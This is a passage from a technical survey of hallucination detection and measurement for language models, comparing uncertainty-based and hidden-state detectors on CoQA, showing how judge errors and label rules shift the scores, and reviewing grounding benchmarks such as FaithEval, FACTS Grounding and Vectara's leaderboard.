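Lin and colleagues also separate uncertainty about a question from confidence in a particular answer. Suppose a model is asked ten times how old Jessica is turning, and it answers 80 nine times and 79 once. Semantic entropy gives the question one score, whichever answer the user receives. A confidence score would be high for "80" and low for "79". They found that confidence more reliably predicted whether a given answer was correct.

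A detector can also ask the model about its own answer. Verbalized confidence asks for a number, such as 0.8, that states how confident the model is. Self-evaluation asks whether the answer is correct and uses the probability of the reply. In OpenHalDet, both prompts repeat the task, including the passage, so self-evaluation, unlike most detectors, lets the model compare its answer with the text. This resembles using an LLM judge, except that the judge is the same model that may have misread the passage the first time.

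### Classifiers on activations

The third kind of detector uses the model's hidden states, the numbers computed inside the network. EigenScore, from *INSIDE* (2024), samples several answers and measures how widely their hidden states spread, which requires no training. SAPLMA trains a small network on labeled examples to distinguish right from wrong answers by their hidden states. HaloScope (2024) tries to reduce the need for labels by estimating which answers are hallucinated and training a classifier on those estimates.

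Another approach, the semantic entropy probe, trains a classifier to predict semantic entropy from the hidden state of a single answer, so it requires no further samples when in use. SpikeScore, the detector from the Vatican Library example, tracks a hallucination score over several turns.

Trained classifiers can use information that the final probabilities don't show, such as the internal signals of answerability found on other datasets. But they can also learn quirks of their training data. Hidden states differ between models, so a classifier trained on one model may be useless for another. *CHORD* trained a classifier on one model's hidden states and tested it on a second model, where its AUROC was between 0.47 and 0.52, close to the 0.5 expected from guessing.

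Their own detector uses the relations among layers, tokens and groups of features instead of the raw values. A simple version that used only distances between tokens scored 0.62 to 0.67 on a new model, about as good as perplexity, which needs no training, but worse than semantic entropy, which scored about 0.75.

### CoQA results from 2026

Three studies from 2026 tested several of these detectors on CoQA. Yang, Zhang and colleagues, in *Zero-source LLM Hallucination Detection with Human-like Criteria Probing*, and Li and colleagues each used Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B. The *CHORD* results below are for Llama-3.1-8B. The table gives AUROC multiplied by 100.

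| Detector | Yang and colleagues, Llama | Li and colleagues, Llama | *CHORD*, Llama | Yang and colleagues, Qwen | Li and colleagues, Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 81.4 | 78.1 | 64.0 | 54.1 | 63.0 |
| Length-normalized entropy | 74.5 | 67.3 | | 54.3 | 63.0 |
| Semantic entropy | 75.3 | 59.3 | 69.2 | 70.6 | 58.2 |
| Word overlap among samples | 77.5 | 67.2 | 66.3 | 59.1 | 59.5 |
| Self-evaluation | 62.5 | 76.7 | | 57.0 | 75.1 |
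| EigenScore | 52.0 | 64.9 | 67.5 | 52.8 | 60.6 |
| HaloScope | 72.1 | 60.3 | | 62.2 | 51.0 |
| SAPLMA | 71.6 | 80.3 | | 80.3 | 70.6 |

For Llama, perplexity scored 6 points higher than semantic entropy in one study and 19 points higher in another, but 5 points lower in the third. For Qwen, Yang and colleagues found perplexity barely better than guessing. EigenScore's results for the same Llama model range from 52.0 to 67.5. These results do not support a general ranking of the detectors, or a firm conclusion about whether sampling ten answers is better than reading the probabilities of one.

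The studies differ in too many ways for a direct comparison. Yang and colleagues labeled an answer as hallucinated if its BLEURT score was 0.5 or lower. BLEURT is a trained measure of how close the answer is in meaning to the reference. Their questions come from CoQA's training data, which has one reference answer per question instead of four. They averaged their results over five random test sets. Semantic entropy's score varied by 4.6 points between those sets, so its 6-point deficit to perplexity is not very reliable.

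Li and colleagues used an instruction-trained version of Llama, with labels assigned by OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini. They sampled five answers per question at a temperature of 1.0. Temperature controls how random the sampling is, and higher values produce more varied answers but also more mistakes. Kuhn and colleagues had obtained their best results on TriviaQA at 0.5. For the same Llama model, a semantic entropy probe scored 79.1, almost 20 points above the semantic entropy it was meant to approximate. This suggests that five samples at a temperature of 1.0 gave a poor estimate of semantic entropy, although the probe may also have picked up other signs of a wrong answer.

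*CHORD* uses only the first question about each story. It also counts abstentions as truthful, while Li and colleagues leave them out.

Some details of the OpenHalDet results also call for caution:

- For Qwen, perplexity and length-normalized entropy have exactly the same score on CoQA, 62.97. The program uses the probabilities of the single main answer when those of the samples are missing, which is probably what happened here.
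- HaloScope scored 60.27 on CoQA for two different Llama models, and most of its scores on the other question-answering datasets are identical too. This looks like a copying error.
- The researchers choose whether a high or low score means risk by looking at the test set, so hardly any detector can fall below 50. A published score of 52 may belong to a detector that pointed slightly the wrong way.

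Even within OpenHalDet, which evaluates every detector on the same answers and labels, the best detector on CoQA depends on the model. For Llama-3.1-8B it was PRISM (81.0), a classifier on hidden states elicited by a special prompt. For Qwen3-8B it was self-evaluation (75.1), and for Qwen3-14B it was MIND (79.0), another classifier on hidden states. PRISM scored only 58.7 on Qwen3-14B. Users therefore have to test a detector on the model they plan to use it with.

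The highest score in any of these CoQA tests is 90.1, for the new detector from Yang and colleagues on Llama's answers. It uses a separate language model with 7 billion parameters to choose criteria such as factual accuracy, weight them, and rate the answer from 1 to 10. The researchers trained this model to predict ratings derived from BLEURT and then tested it against BLEURT labels, so part of its lead may come from learning which answers BLEURT rates highly. The detector is also meant to work without reference text, so its score does not show that it can verify answers against a passage.

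### Changing the labels

Yang and colleagues also scored detectors on the same Llama model and TriviaQA with two other kinds of labels. Perplexity had an AUROC of 0.855 with labels from ROUGE, but only 0.538 with labels from DeepSeek-V3, a language model acting as judge. SelfCheckGPT, which compares the main answer with further samples, changed only from 0.739 to 0.714, so it scored well below perplexity with the ROUGE labels but well above it with the DeepSeek-V3 labels.

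*The Illusion of Progress* (2025) reports a broader test of this problem, in which Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B answered questions from Natural Questions, TriviaQA and SQuAD. The researchers labeled every answer twice, once with a ROUGE-L threshold of 0.3 and once with GPT-4o-mini as judge. The models received no passages, even for SQuAD, which normally includes them, so the study tests answers from memory rather than reading comprehension.

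The largest change was for Mistral on Natural Questions, where the AUROC of perplexity fell from 0.852 to 0.584. The paper reports this as a 45.9 percent drop because it divides the difference by the lower score, but relative to the starting value the drop is 31 percent. The advantage over random guessing, which has an AUROC of 0.5, fell by 76 percent, from 0.352 to 0.084.

Semantic entropy was more stable. Its average score over the three datasets fell from 0.782 to 0.712 for Mistral and rose from 0.751 to 0.760 for Llama. Perplexity's score also rose slightly for Llama, from 0.715 to 0.725, so an LLM judge doesn't always make perplexity look worse. The OpenHalDet result of 78.1 on CoQA is another example. The effect of the label rule seems to depend on how a model writes its answers.

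Because ROUGE-L penalizes long answers, a detector whose scores depend on length will tend to match ROUGE-L labels even if it measures nothing else. For Mistral, EigenScore had a correlation of 0.89 with answer length, and its AUROC on Natural Questions fell from 0.873 to 0.669 when the judge replaced ROUGE. In another experiment, repeating the sentences in Mistral's answers four times, without changing their content, raised the AUROC on Natural Questions under ROUGE labels from 0.852 to 0.964.

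Length also predicted the judge's labels, so its predictive power does not come only from a flaw in ROUGE. The table shows the average AUROC over the three datasets, with five worked examples in the prompt and labels from GPT-4o-mini.

| Detector | Llama | Mistral |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.773 | 0.732 |
| Perplexity | 0.784 | 0.635 |
| Length-normalized entropy | 0.759 | 0.659 |
| EigenScore | 0.747 | 0.694 |
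| Length of the answer | 0.671 | 0.693 |
| Average length of the samples | 0.721 | 0.713 |
| Variation in length among the samples | 0.751 | 0.610 |

For Mistral, the average length of the samples beat every detector in the table except semantic entropy. For Llama, the variation in length did slightly better than EigenScore. Wrong answers tended to be longer, perhaps because a model adds explanations when it lacks the answer. The study counts refusals as hallucinations, which may strengthen the link between length and wrong answers, since a refusal often takes a full sentence and a right answer two words.

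The researchers compared the labels from ROUGE and the judge with human judgments of 200 Mistral answers. The judge's agreement with people was 0.723, while ROUGE's was only 0.142. However, the researchers deliberately included many answers on which ROUGE and the judge disagreed. This helps show which is usually right when they disagree, but it makes the weaker one look worse than it would on ordinary answers. ROUGE's precision was 0.401, so people found most of the answers it marked as hallucinated acceptable, although the paper in places describes its precision as high.

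None of these results come from CoQA, where the passage should make a model's answers shorter and more uniform. With the 0.3 threshold, though, a detector could still score well there just by picking out full sentences. A study that reports a new detector's AUROC on CoQA should also report the AUROC of answer length, which takes almost no computation.

### Confident misreadings

These methods miss errors that the model makes consistently, and better labels would not remove this main limit. A detector measures whether the model might have answered differently, so it finds no uncertainty when the model misreads a passage the same way every time. If the model always takes "he" to mean McAuliffe, it will answer that Cuccinelli is a Democrat in every sample. The same can happen when the passage contradicts something the model learned strongly in training.

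Uncertainty can also be high when every answer is supported. For example, the two human answers about Jenny's new room are "yes" and "she loved it". The second entails the first but not the reverse, because a person can like a room without loving it, so a strict entailment model would count two meanings. Lin and colleagues give a similar example without a passage. The Philadelphia Eagles won a Super Bowl in February 2018, at the end of the 2017 season, so 2017 and 2018 are both reasonable answers when asked which year they won.

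The table shows the semantic entropy of four invented sets of ten samples, where the probability of each meaning is the share of samples with that meaning.

| Question | Samples | Entropy | Supported? | Matches the reference? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How old would she be? | "80" ten times | 0 | yes | yes |
| What party does he (Cuccinelli) belong to? | "Democrat" ten times | 0 | no (contradicting) | no |
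| Did Jenny like her new room? | "Yes" five times, "She loved it" five times | 0.69 | yes | yes |
| Was the American Anthropological Association evolutionist? | "Yes" ten times | 0 | no (added) | yes |

The detector can't distinguish the second row from the first, and it raises a false alarm in the third. In the last row, the answer is unsupported but matches the reference, so the usual test would count the detector's low score as a success and would penalize a detector that flagged the answer.

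All the CoQA scores in this comparison have that limitation to some degree. BLEURT compares the answer only with the reference. In OpenHalDet, GPT-4o-mini also receives the passage, but it is instructed to mark an answer as correct if it agrees with an acceptable reference. The SpikeScore labels come from a judge that never receives the passage. An AUROC of 0.80 on CoQA therefore means that the detector is fairly good at predicting disagreement with the annotators. Measuring the share of unsupported answers it catches would require new labels based on the passage.

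A detector could filter answers first, and a slower checker would then examine only the ones it flags. This would save money on the many easy questions, but every confident misreading would reach the user unchecked. Someone would have to check a random sample of the unflagged answers against their passages to estimate how many misreadings get through.

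## How often models give unsupported answers

The measured rate of unsupported answers depends on which questions the model is asked, which replies count as answers, and how often the checker is wrong. Two careful studies of the same model can therefore report very different rates.

### A worked evaluation on CoQA

The figures in this example are illustrative. Researchers pick 200 passages at random from CoQA's development set and take 16 answerable questions on each, 3,200 in total. They supply the human answers as the conversation history, so that every question keeps its meaning. Because CoQA has so few unanswerable questions, they also write two new ones for each passage, such as "How old is Annie?", and a second person confirms that the passage doesn't give the answer. These 400 questions come at the end of the conversations, so they can't affect the other questions.

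The researchers prompt the model to use only the passage and to reply "not stated" if the answer isn't there. They fix this wording before seeing any results, because in tests by Slobodkin and colleagues a similar hint raised one model's abstention score by almost 80 points. They also keep the sampling settings that users would have. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, advises against lowering the temperature to get steadier scores, because this can also change the average. In one of his examples, a model's chance of getting a true-or-false question right is spread evenly between 1/3 and 1 across questions. Its average score is 67 percent with ordinary sampling but 75 percent if it always picks the likelier answer. Sampling several answers to each question gives a steadier score without this distortion.

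The model answers 3,000 of the answerable questions. A checker reads each answer with its passage and conversation and flags 300 as unsupported. Answers to the added questions don't need checking, because the passages don't support any of them.

| Questions | Number | Abstentions | Answers | Flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answerable | 3,200 | 200 | 3,000 | 300 |
| Unanswerable | 400 | 280 | 120 | all 120 are unsupported |

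Answerable and unanswerable questions need separate rates of unsupported answers, because a combined rate depends on how many of each kind there are. The model gave unsupported answers to 30 percent of the unanswerable questions. If 200 of its answers to the answerable questions were also unsupported, the combined rate would be 320 out of 3,600, or 8.9 percent. With four unanswerable questions per passage instead of two, it would be 11 percent. Abstentions on answerable questions, 6.3 percent here, also need a separate rate.

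### Correcting for the checker's mistakes

To find out how often the checker is wrong, people label a random 600 of the 3,000 answers, three per passage, without seeing its verdicts. They find 40 unsupported answers, of which the checker flagged 32, and 560 supported ones, of which it flagged 28. Its sensitivity, the share of unsupported answers it flags, is 32/40 = 0.80. Its specificity, the share of supported answers it accepts, is 532/560 = 0.95. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend a correction from epidemiology, the Rogan–Gladen estimator:

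p = (observed + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

This is the formula applied earlier to GauntletScore, with specificity in place of the rate of false rejections. With 10 percent of answers flagged, it gives (0.10 + 0.95 − 1) / (0.80 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.05/0.75, or 6.7 percent. For the 3,000 answers, that means:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsupported | 160 | 40 | 200 |
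| Supported | 140 | 2,660 | 2,800 |
| Total | 300 | 2,700 | 3,000 |

Only about 53 percent of the flagged answers are truly unsupported, because supported answers are 14 times as common.

Lee and colleagues show that the raw rate is too high for good models and too low for bad ones. For this checker, the two kinds of mistake cancel out at a true rate of 20 percent. If a model's true rate is 40 percent, the checker would flag only 35 percent of its answers. The measured difference between any two models is also a quarter smaller than the true difference.

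The correction makes the estimate less precise. If we ignore for now that several answers share a passage, the corrected rate has a 95 percent interval of about ±2.9 points. The 600 human labels alone also give a rate of 6.7 percent (40/600), but with an interval of only ±2.0 points, so for this one model the researchers would do better to report the human figure. PPI++ narrows the interval slightly further, to about ±1.7 points. It starts from the human figure and adjusts it if the checker flags a different share of the labeled sample than of all the answers.

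The researchers could reuse the checker's sensitivity and specificity for a second model without collecting new labels, but only if the checker errs at the same rates on both models' answers. If the second model writes full sentences, for example, the checker's specificity might be 0.92 instead of 0.95. If it again flags 10 percent of answers, the true rate of unsupported answers is 0.02/0.72 = 2.8 percent, but the reused figures would still give 6.7 percent.

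Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found such a failure on MMLU-Pro, a set of exam questions without passages. He measures a judge by J = sensitivity + specificity − 1, the denominator of the correction. On biology questions, the judge Mistral Large had a J of 0.38 for one model's answers and 0.09 for another's. A comparison that used the same judge error rates for both models ranked them in the wrong order with high confidence. Dividing by a small J magnifies every error in the estimates, so a weak judge makes the correction unreliable even for a single model.

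If the checker in the example flagged only 4 percent of answers, fewer than its expected false alarms, the formula would give a negative rate. That can happen by chance or because the specificity figure is wrong. *Catching One in Five* (2026), a study of LLM judges for agents that carry out transactions, concludes that a judge's reported rate of 0 percent puts no limit on the true rate unless people label some cases independently.

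### Many answers about one passage

The intervals above treat the 3,000 answers as independent, but answers about the same passage tend to be right or wrong together. A confusing story causes several mistakes, and a model that mixes up two characters may do so in every question about them. In the extreme case, where a model answers either all or none of the questions about each passage correctly, the 200 passages provide only 200 independent results.

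If every passage has m answers and ρ is the correlation between answers about the same passage, n answers are worth

n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent ones. With 15 answers per passage and 10 percent flagged, the interval widens as follows:

| Correlation ρ | Equivalent independent answers | 95% interval for the flagged share |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3,000 | 8.9 to 11.1% |
| 0.1 | 1,250 | 8.3 to 11.7% |
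| 0.5 | 375 | 7.0 to 13.0% |

Both of these correlations are realistic. Miller computed standard errors for Anthropic models on DROP, a reading dataset with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, or about 16 per passage. Allowing for the grouping of questions by passage raised the standard error from 0.44 to 1.34 points. On RACE-H, which has about three questions per passage, it rose only from 0.46 to 0.51. If every passage in a dataset had the same number of questions, these increases would correspond to correlations of about 0.5 for DROP and 0.1 for RACE-H.

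Spreading the questions over more passages makes the estimate more precise. If answers on the same passage have a correlation of 0.1, 3,000 answers give the same precision as 2,000 independent ones when there are six on each of 500 passages, but only 1,250 when there are 15 on each of 200. *CHORD* spreads its questions the most, with one per story.

Miller also recommends comparing two models question by question, because models tend to do badly on the same questions. If each model's rate has a standard error of 0.85 points and their results have a correlation of 0.5, the difference between the rates also has a standard error of 0.85 points. Treating the results as unrelated would give 1.2 points.

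A bootstrap can combine the correction for judge error with the adjustment for grouping. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) describes one for a study of reviews of 82 scientific papers. A program draws that many papers at random, allowing repeats, and keeps each paper's data together. It also draws new values for the judge's sensitivity and specificity, to reflect the uncertainty from having few human labels, and then applies the correction. After 10,000 repetitions, the middle 95 percent of the results form the confidence interval. For CoQA, the program would draw passages instead of papers. With very few passages, a more specialized method may be necessary. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) reports that standard intervals for grouped questions can fail on small datasets, and that a Bayesian model of the groups does better.

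### Answers the model may have seen

Because CoQA has been public since 2018, a model may reproduce the answer "Three" from its training data instead of counting Jessica's visitors. The checker would correctly accept that answer, but the measured rate of unsupported answers would then be lower than the rate on new documents.

One way to test whether a model was trained on the stories in CoQA is to ask it the questions without the passages. A model could easily guess that a kitten is white, but if it often gives the right names and numbers from obscure children's stories, those stories were probably in its training data. A model that fails the test may still have been trained on them, because it may produce a memorized answer only when given the passage.

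A stronger test uses new stories, written after the model's training ended and about as difficult as those in CoQA. If the model gives unsupported answers clearly more often on the new stories, earlier exposure to CoQA is a likely reason. Changing names and numbers in the old passages takes less work, but the results are harder to interpret, because in MemoReason models also did worse with invented details when nothing suggested that they were recalling the original answer.

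### FaithEval

FaithEval measures what models do with a passage that has something wrong with it. Ming, Purushwalkam and colleagues (2025), in *FaithEval*, tested 18 models, none newer than September 2024, on 4,900 questions of three kinds:

- In the unanswerable task, a language model rewrote the passage to remove the evidence. One passage gives figures for how people in Dallas commuted in 2015, while the question is about 2009. The right reply is "unknown".
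- In the inconsistent task, two documents disagree. The tiger in *Life of Pi* is called Richard Parker in one and William Shakespeare in the other, and the right reply is "conflict".
- In the counterfactual task, a passage argues for something false, such as that wood is magnetic. The model then has to choose "Wood is magnetic" as the reason a branch floats.

The first two tasks draw on ten existing datasets, including SQuAD and NewsQA but not CoQA. The prompt included an instruction to use only the passage, and for the unanswerable and inconsistent tasks it also specified what to reply. A program counted a response as correct if it included the expected answer.

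Every model scored lower when the evidence was missing, by 13.6 to 68.4 points. Phi-3-medium, a Microsoft model, answered 75.8 percent of the questions correctly from the original passages but recognized only 7.4 percent of the unanswerable ones. On the inconsistent passages, the GPT-4 models averaged 89.35 percent and the Phi-3 models 5.8 percent. Failures on these passages show that the model did not report the conflict between the two documents, but not all of them are unsupported answers in the usual sense, because "Richard Parker" follows from one of the documents.

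In the counterfactual task, GPT-4o chose the answer in the passage only 47.5 percent of the time. Without a passage, it answered 96.3 percent of the original science questions correctly. The 47.5 percent figure is probably out of date, since the newer models that Jeripity Venkata tested always followed a false sentence when the prompt told them to use only the document. But that test was easier because a single sentence stated the answer directly.

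Asking models to explain their reasoning improved results on the unanswerable task, but the best model still reached only 71.8 percent. The prompt asked for the answer first and the explanation afterwards. Some of the gain may therefore come from the scoring, which accepts "unknown" anywhere in the response, even after a wrong answer. When Ming and colleagues added the special instruction about conflicts to ordinary passages, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's accuracy fell from 90 to 85 percent.

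### FACTS Grounding

FACTS Grounding, from Google, tests long answers about long documents. The tasks are to summarize a document, rewrite it or answer questions about it. The documents are up to 32,000 tokens long and cover subjects such as law, medicine and finance. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) describes the second version, released in December 2025 with the same prompts but new judges. Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5 each judge whether the document or the request supports every claim that needs support. They separately judge whether the response adequately answers the request, and a response that doesn't is counted as inaccurate. Otherwise, a model could score well by saying almost nothing. The final score is the average of the two judges' scores.

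FACTS Grounding is one of four benchmarks in the FACTS suite. The others test answers about images, answers from memory and answers found by web search. Google DeepMind (2025) ranked models by their average score across all four, and Gemini 3 Pro came first. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored higher than Gemini 3 Pro on grounding alone.

| Model | Grounding | Whole suite |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 74.2 ± 2.0 | 62.1 |
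| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 69.9 ± 2.1 | 50.4 |
| GPT-5 | 69.6 ± 2.1 | 61.8 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 69.0 ± 2.1 | 68.8 |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 62.1 ± 3.3 | 51.3 |
| GPT-5.1 | 50.0 ± 2.3 | 49.4 |
| o3 | 36.2 ± 2.2 | 52.0 |

Gemini 3 Pro's two scores are almost the same by coincidence, since its scores on the other three benchmarks range from 46.1 to 83.8. All these models are about a year old, so the table does not cover the strongest models of late 2026.

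Because the judges make errors, a grounding score of 74.2 doesn't mean that 25.8 percent of the responses contained unsupported claims. Cheng and colleagues compared the judges' verdicts with human ratings of 320 responses, and the error rates can be calculated from their published figures. GPT-5 rejected 46 of the 68 ungrounded responses and accepted 183 of the 252 grounded ones. Gemini 2.5 Flash rejected 33 of the ungrounded responses and accepted 210 of the grounded ones.

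If the judges made the same mistakes on the leaderboard, a model with no ungrounded responses would score about 78, and one with only ungrounded responses would score about 42. Gemini 2.5 Pro would then be close to the highest possible score. But o3 scored below 42, so either the judges treat its responses differently or many of those responses failed the check on whether they answered the request. Either way, a single correction for judge error would not work for every model in the table.

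Scores from the two versions also can't be compared, because the judges differ. LLM Stats' *FACTS Grounding* lists 87.8 percent for a June 2025 preview of Gemini 2.5 Pro, 13.6 points higher than the model's later score. The higher score presumably comes from the first version. In the comparison with human ratings, the three original judges caught only 15 to 29 percent of the ungrounded responses, so the later score probably reflects stricter judges rather than a worse model.

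### Vectara's leaderboard

Since 2023, Vectara has ranked models by how often their summaries contain hallucinations. By late 2025 the best models' scores were so close together that the company replaced its 1,000 articles with a harder set of more than 7,700, some as long as 32,000 tokens. About half are fairly simple, such as a news feature on panic attacks, and half are complex, such as a technical manual for an electronic device. Vectara prompts each model to summarize an article in no more than a fifth of its length, using only the article's contents and without inferring anything. The company's classifier, HHEM, scores each summary from 0 to 1, and any summary that scores below 0.5 counts as hallucinated.

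At the launch in November 2025, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite had the lowest rate, 3.3 percent. Gemini 3 Pro had 13.6 percent, and Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 and Grok 4 were all above 10 percent. Rates were generally higher for longer and more complex articles. With this many articles, chance shifts a rate by less than a percentage point either way, but HHEM's mistakes could shift it much more. An open version of HHEM did poorly on whole summaries in the comparison by Tamber and colleagues, although the leaderboard uses a commercial version.

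The ban on inference may also help explain why a small model came first. A model can follow the rule by copying sentences from the article, but breaks it by drawing even a sensible conclusion from them. None of the large reasoning models that Vectara singled out did well, which fits this explanation but doesn't establish it.

Results differ between judges, even within one company. The *EMNLP 2025 FaithJudge Poster* (2025) reports hallucination rates of 6.26 percent for Gemini 2.5 Flash, 15.85 percent for GPT-4o and 16.05 percent for Claude 3.7 Sonnet on the FaithJudge leaderboard, which covers summaries, answers to questions and descriptions of structured data.

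### Why the rates differ

The benchmarks differ from one another, and from CoQA, in almost everything that affects a rate:

| Test | Source | Response | Judge | Refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FaithEval, unanswerable | several paragraphs | a few words | phrase matching | correct |
| FACTS Grounding v2 | up to 32,000 tokens | long | Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5 | inaccurate |
| Vectara | up to 32,000 tokens | summary | HHEM | left out of the rate |
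| CoQA | 271 words on average | 2.7 words on average | depends on the study | depends on the study |

Response length alone can produce a large gap in error rates. If 1 percent of a model's claims are unsupported, and the errors are independent, then 1 percent of its one-claim answers are unsupported, while a 30-claim summary has a 26 percent chance of containing at least one unsupported claim (1 − 0.99³⁰). The same model could therefore score very well on CoQA and poorly on FACTS Grounding, even with the same error rate per claim on both.

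Refusals can also change a rate considerably. Suppose a model refuses 10 of 100 requests, gives 9 unsupported responses and gives 81 good ones. Vectara leaves out refusals, so the model's hallucination rate would be 9 out of 90, or 10 percent. FACTS Grounding would count the refusals as failures, and with perfect judges the model would score 81. Vectara publishes the share of articles each model summarized, and limits its main chart to models that summarized at least 95 percent, so that a model can't reach the top by refusing difficult articles.

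### What bears on short conversational answers

The results for long documents are weak evidence about answers of two or three words. FaithEval's unanswerable questions are closer to CoQA because the answers are short, but the models it tested are old and each question is asked on its own. PFaithBench is more recent and also tests short answers. Its over-answering rates are relevant to the unanswerable questions added in the worked example, but CoQA itself contains hardly any unanswerable questions.

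Strong models probably give unsupported answers much less often when a short text does answer the question. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was right on 95.7 percent of MemoReason's questions about real subjects, a third of which called for abstention. The other 4.3 percent can include refusals as well as wrong answers, so it isn't a rate of unsupported answers. Unlike most of CoQA's questions, these also didn't depend on earlier turns.

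The recent CoQA studies described earlier, including *CHORD*, SpikeScore and OpenHalDet, don't measure how often models give answers that the passage doesn't support, because their labels depend on agreement with the reference answer.
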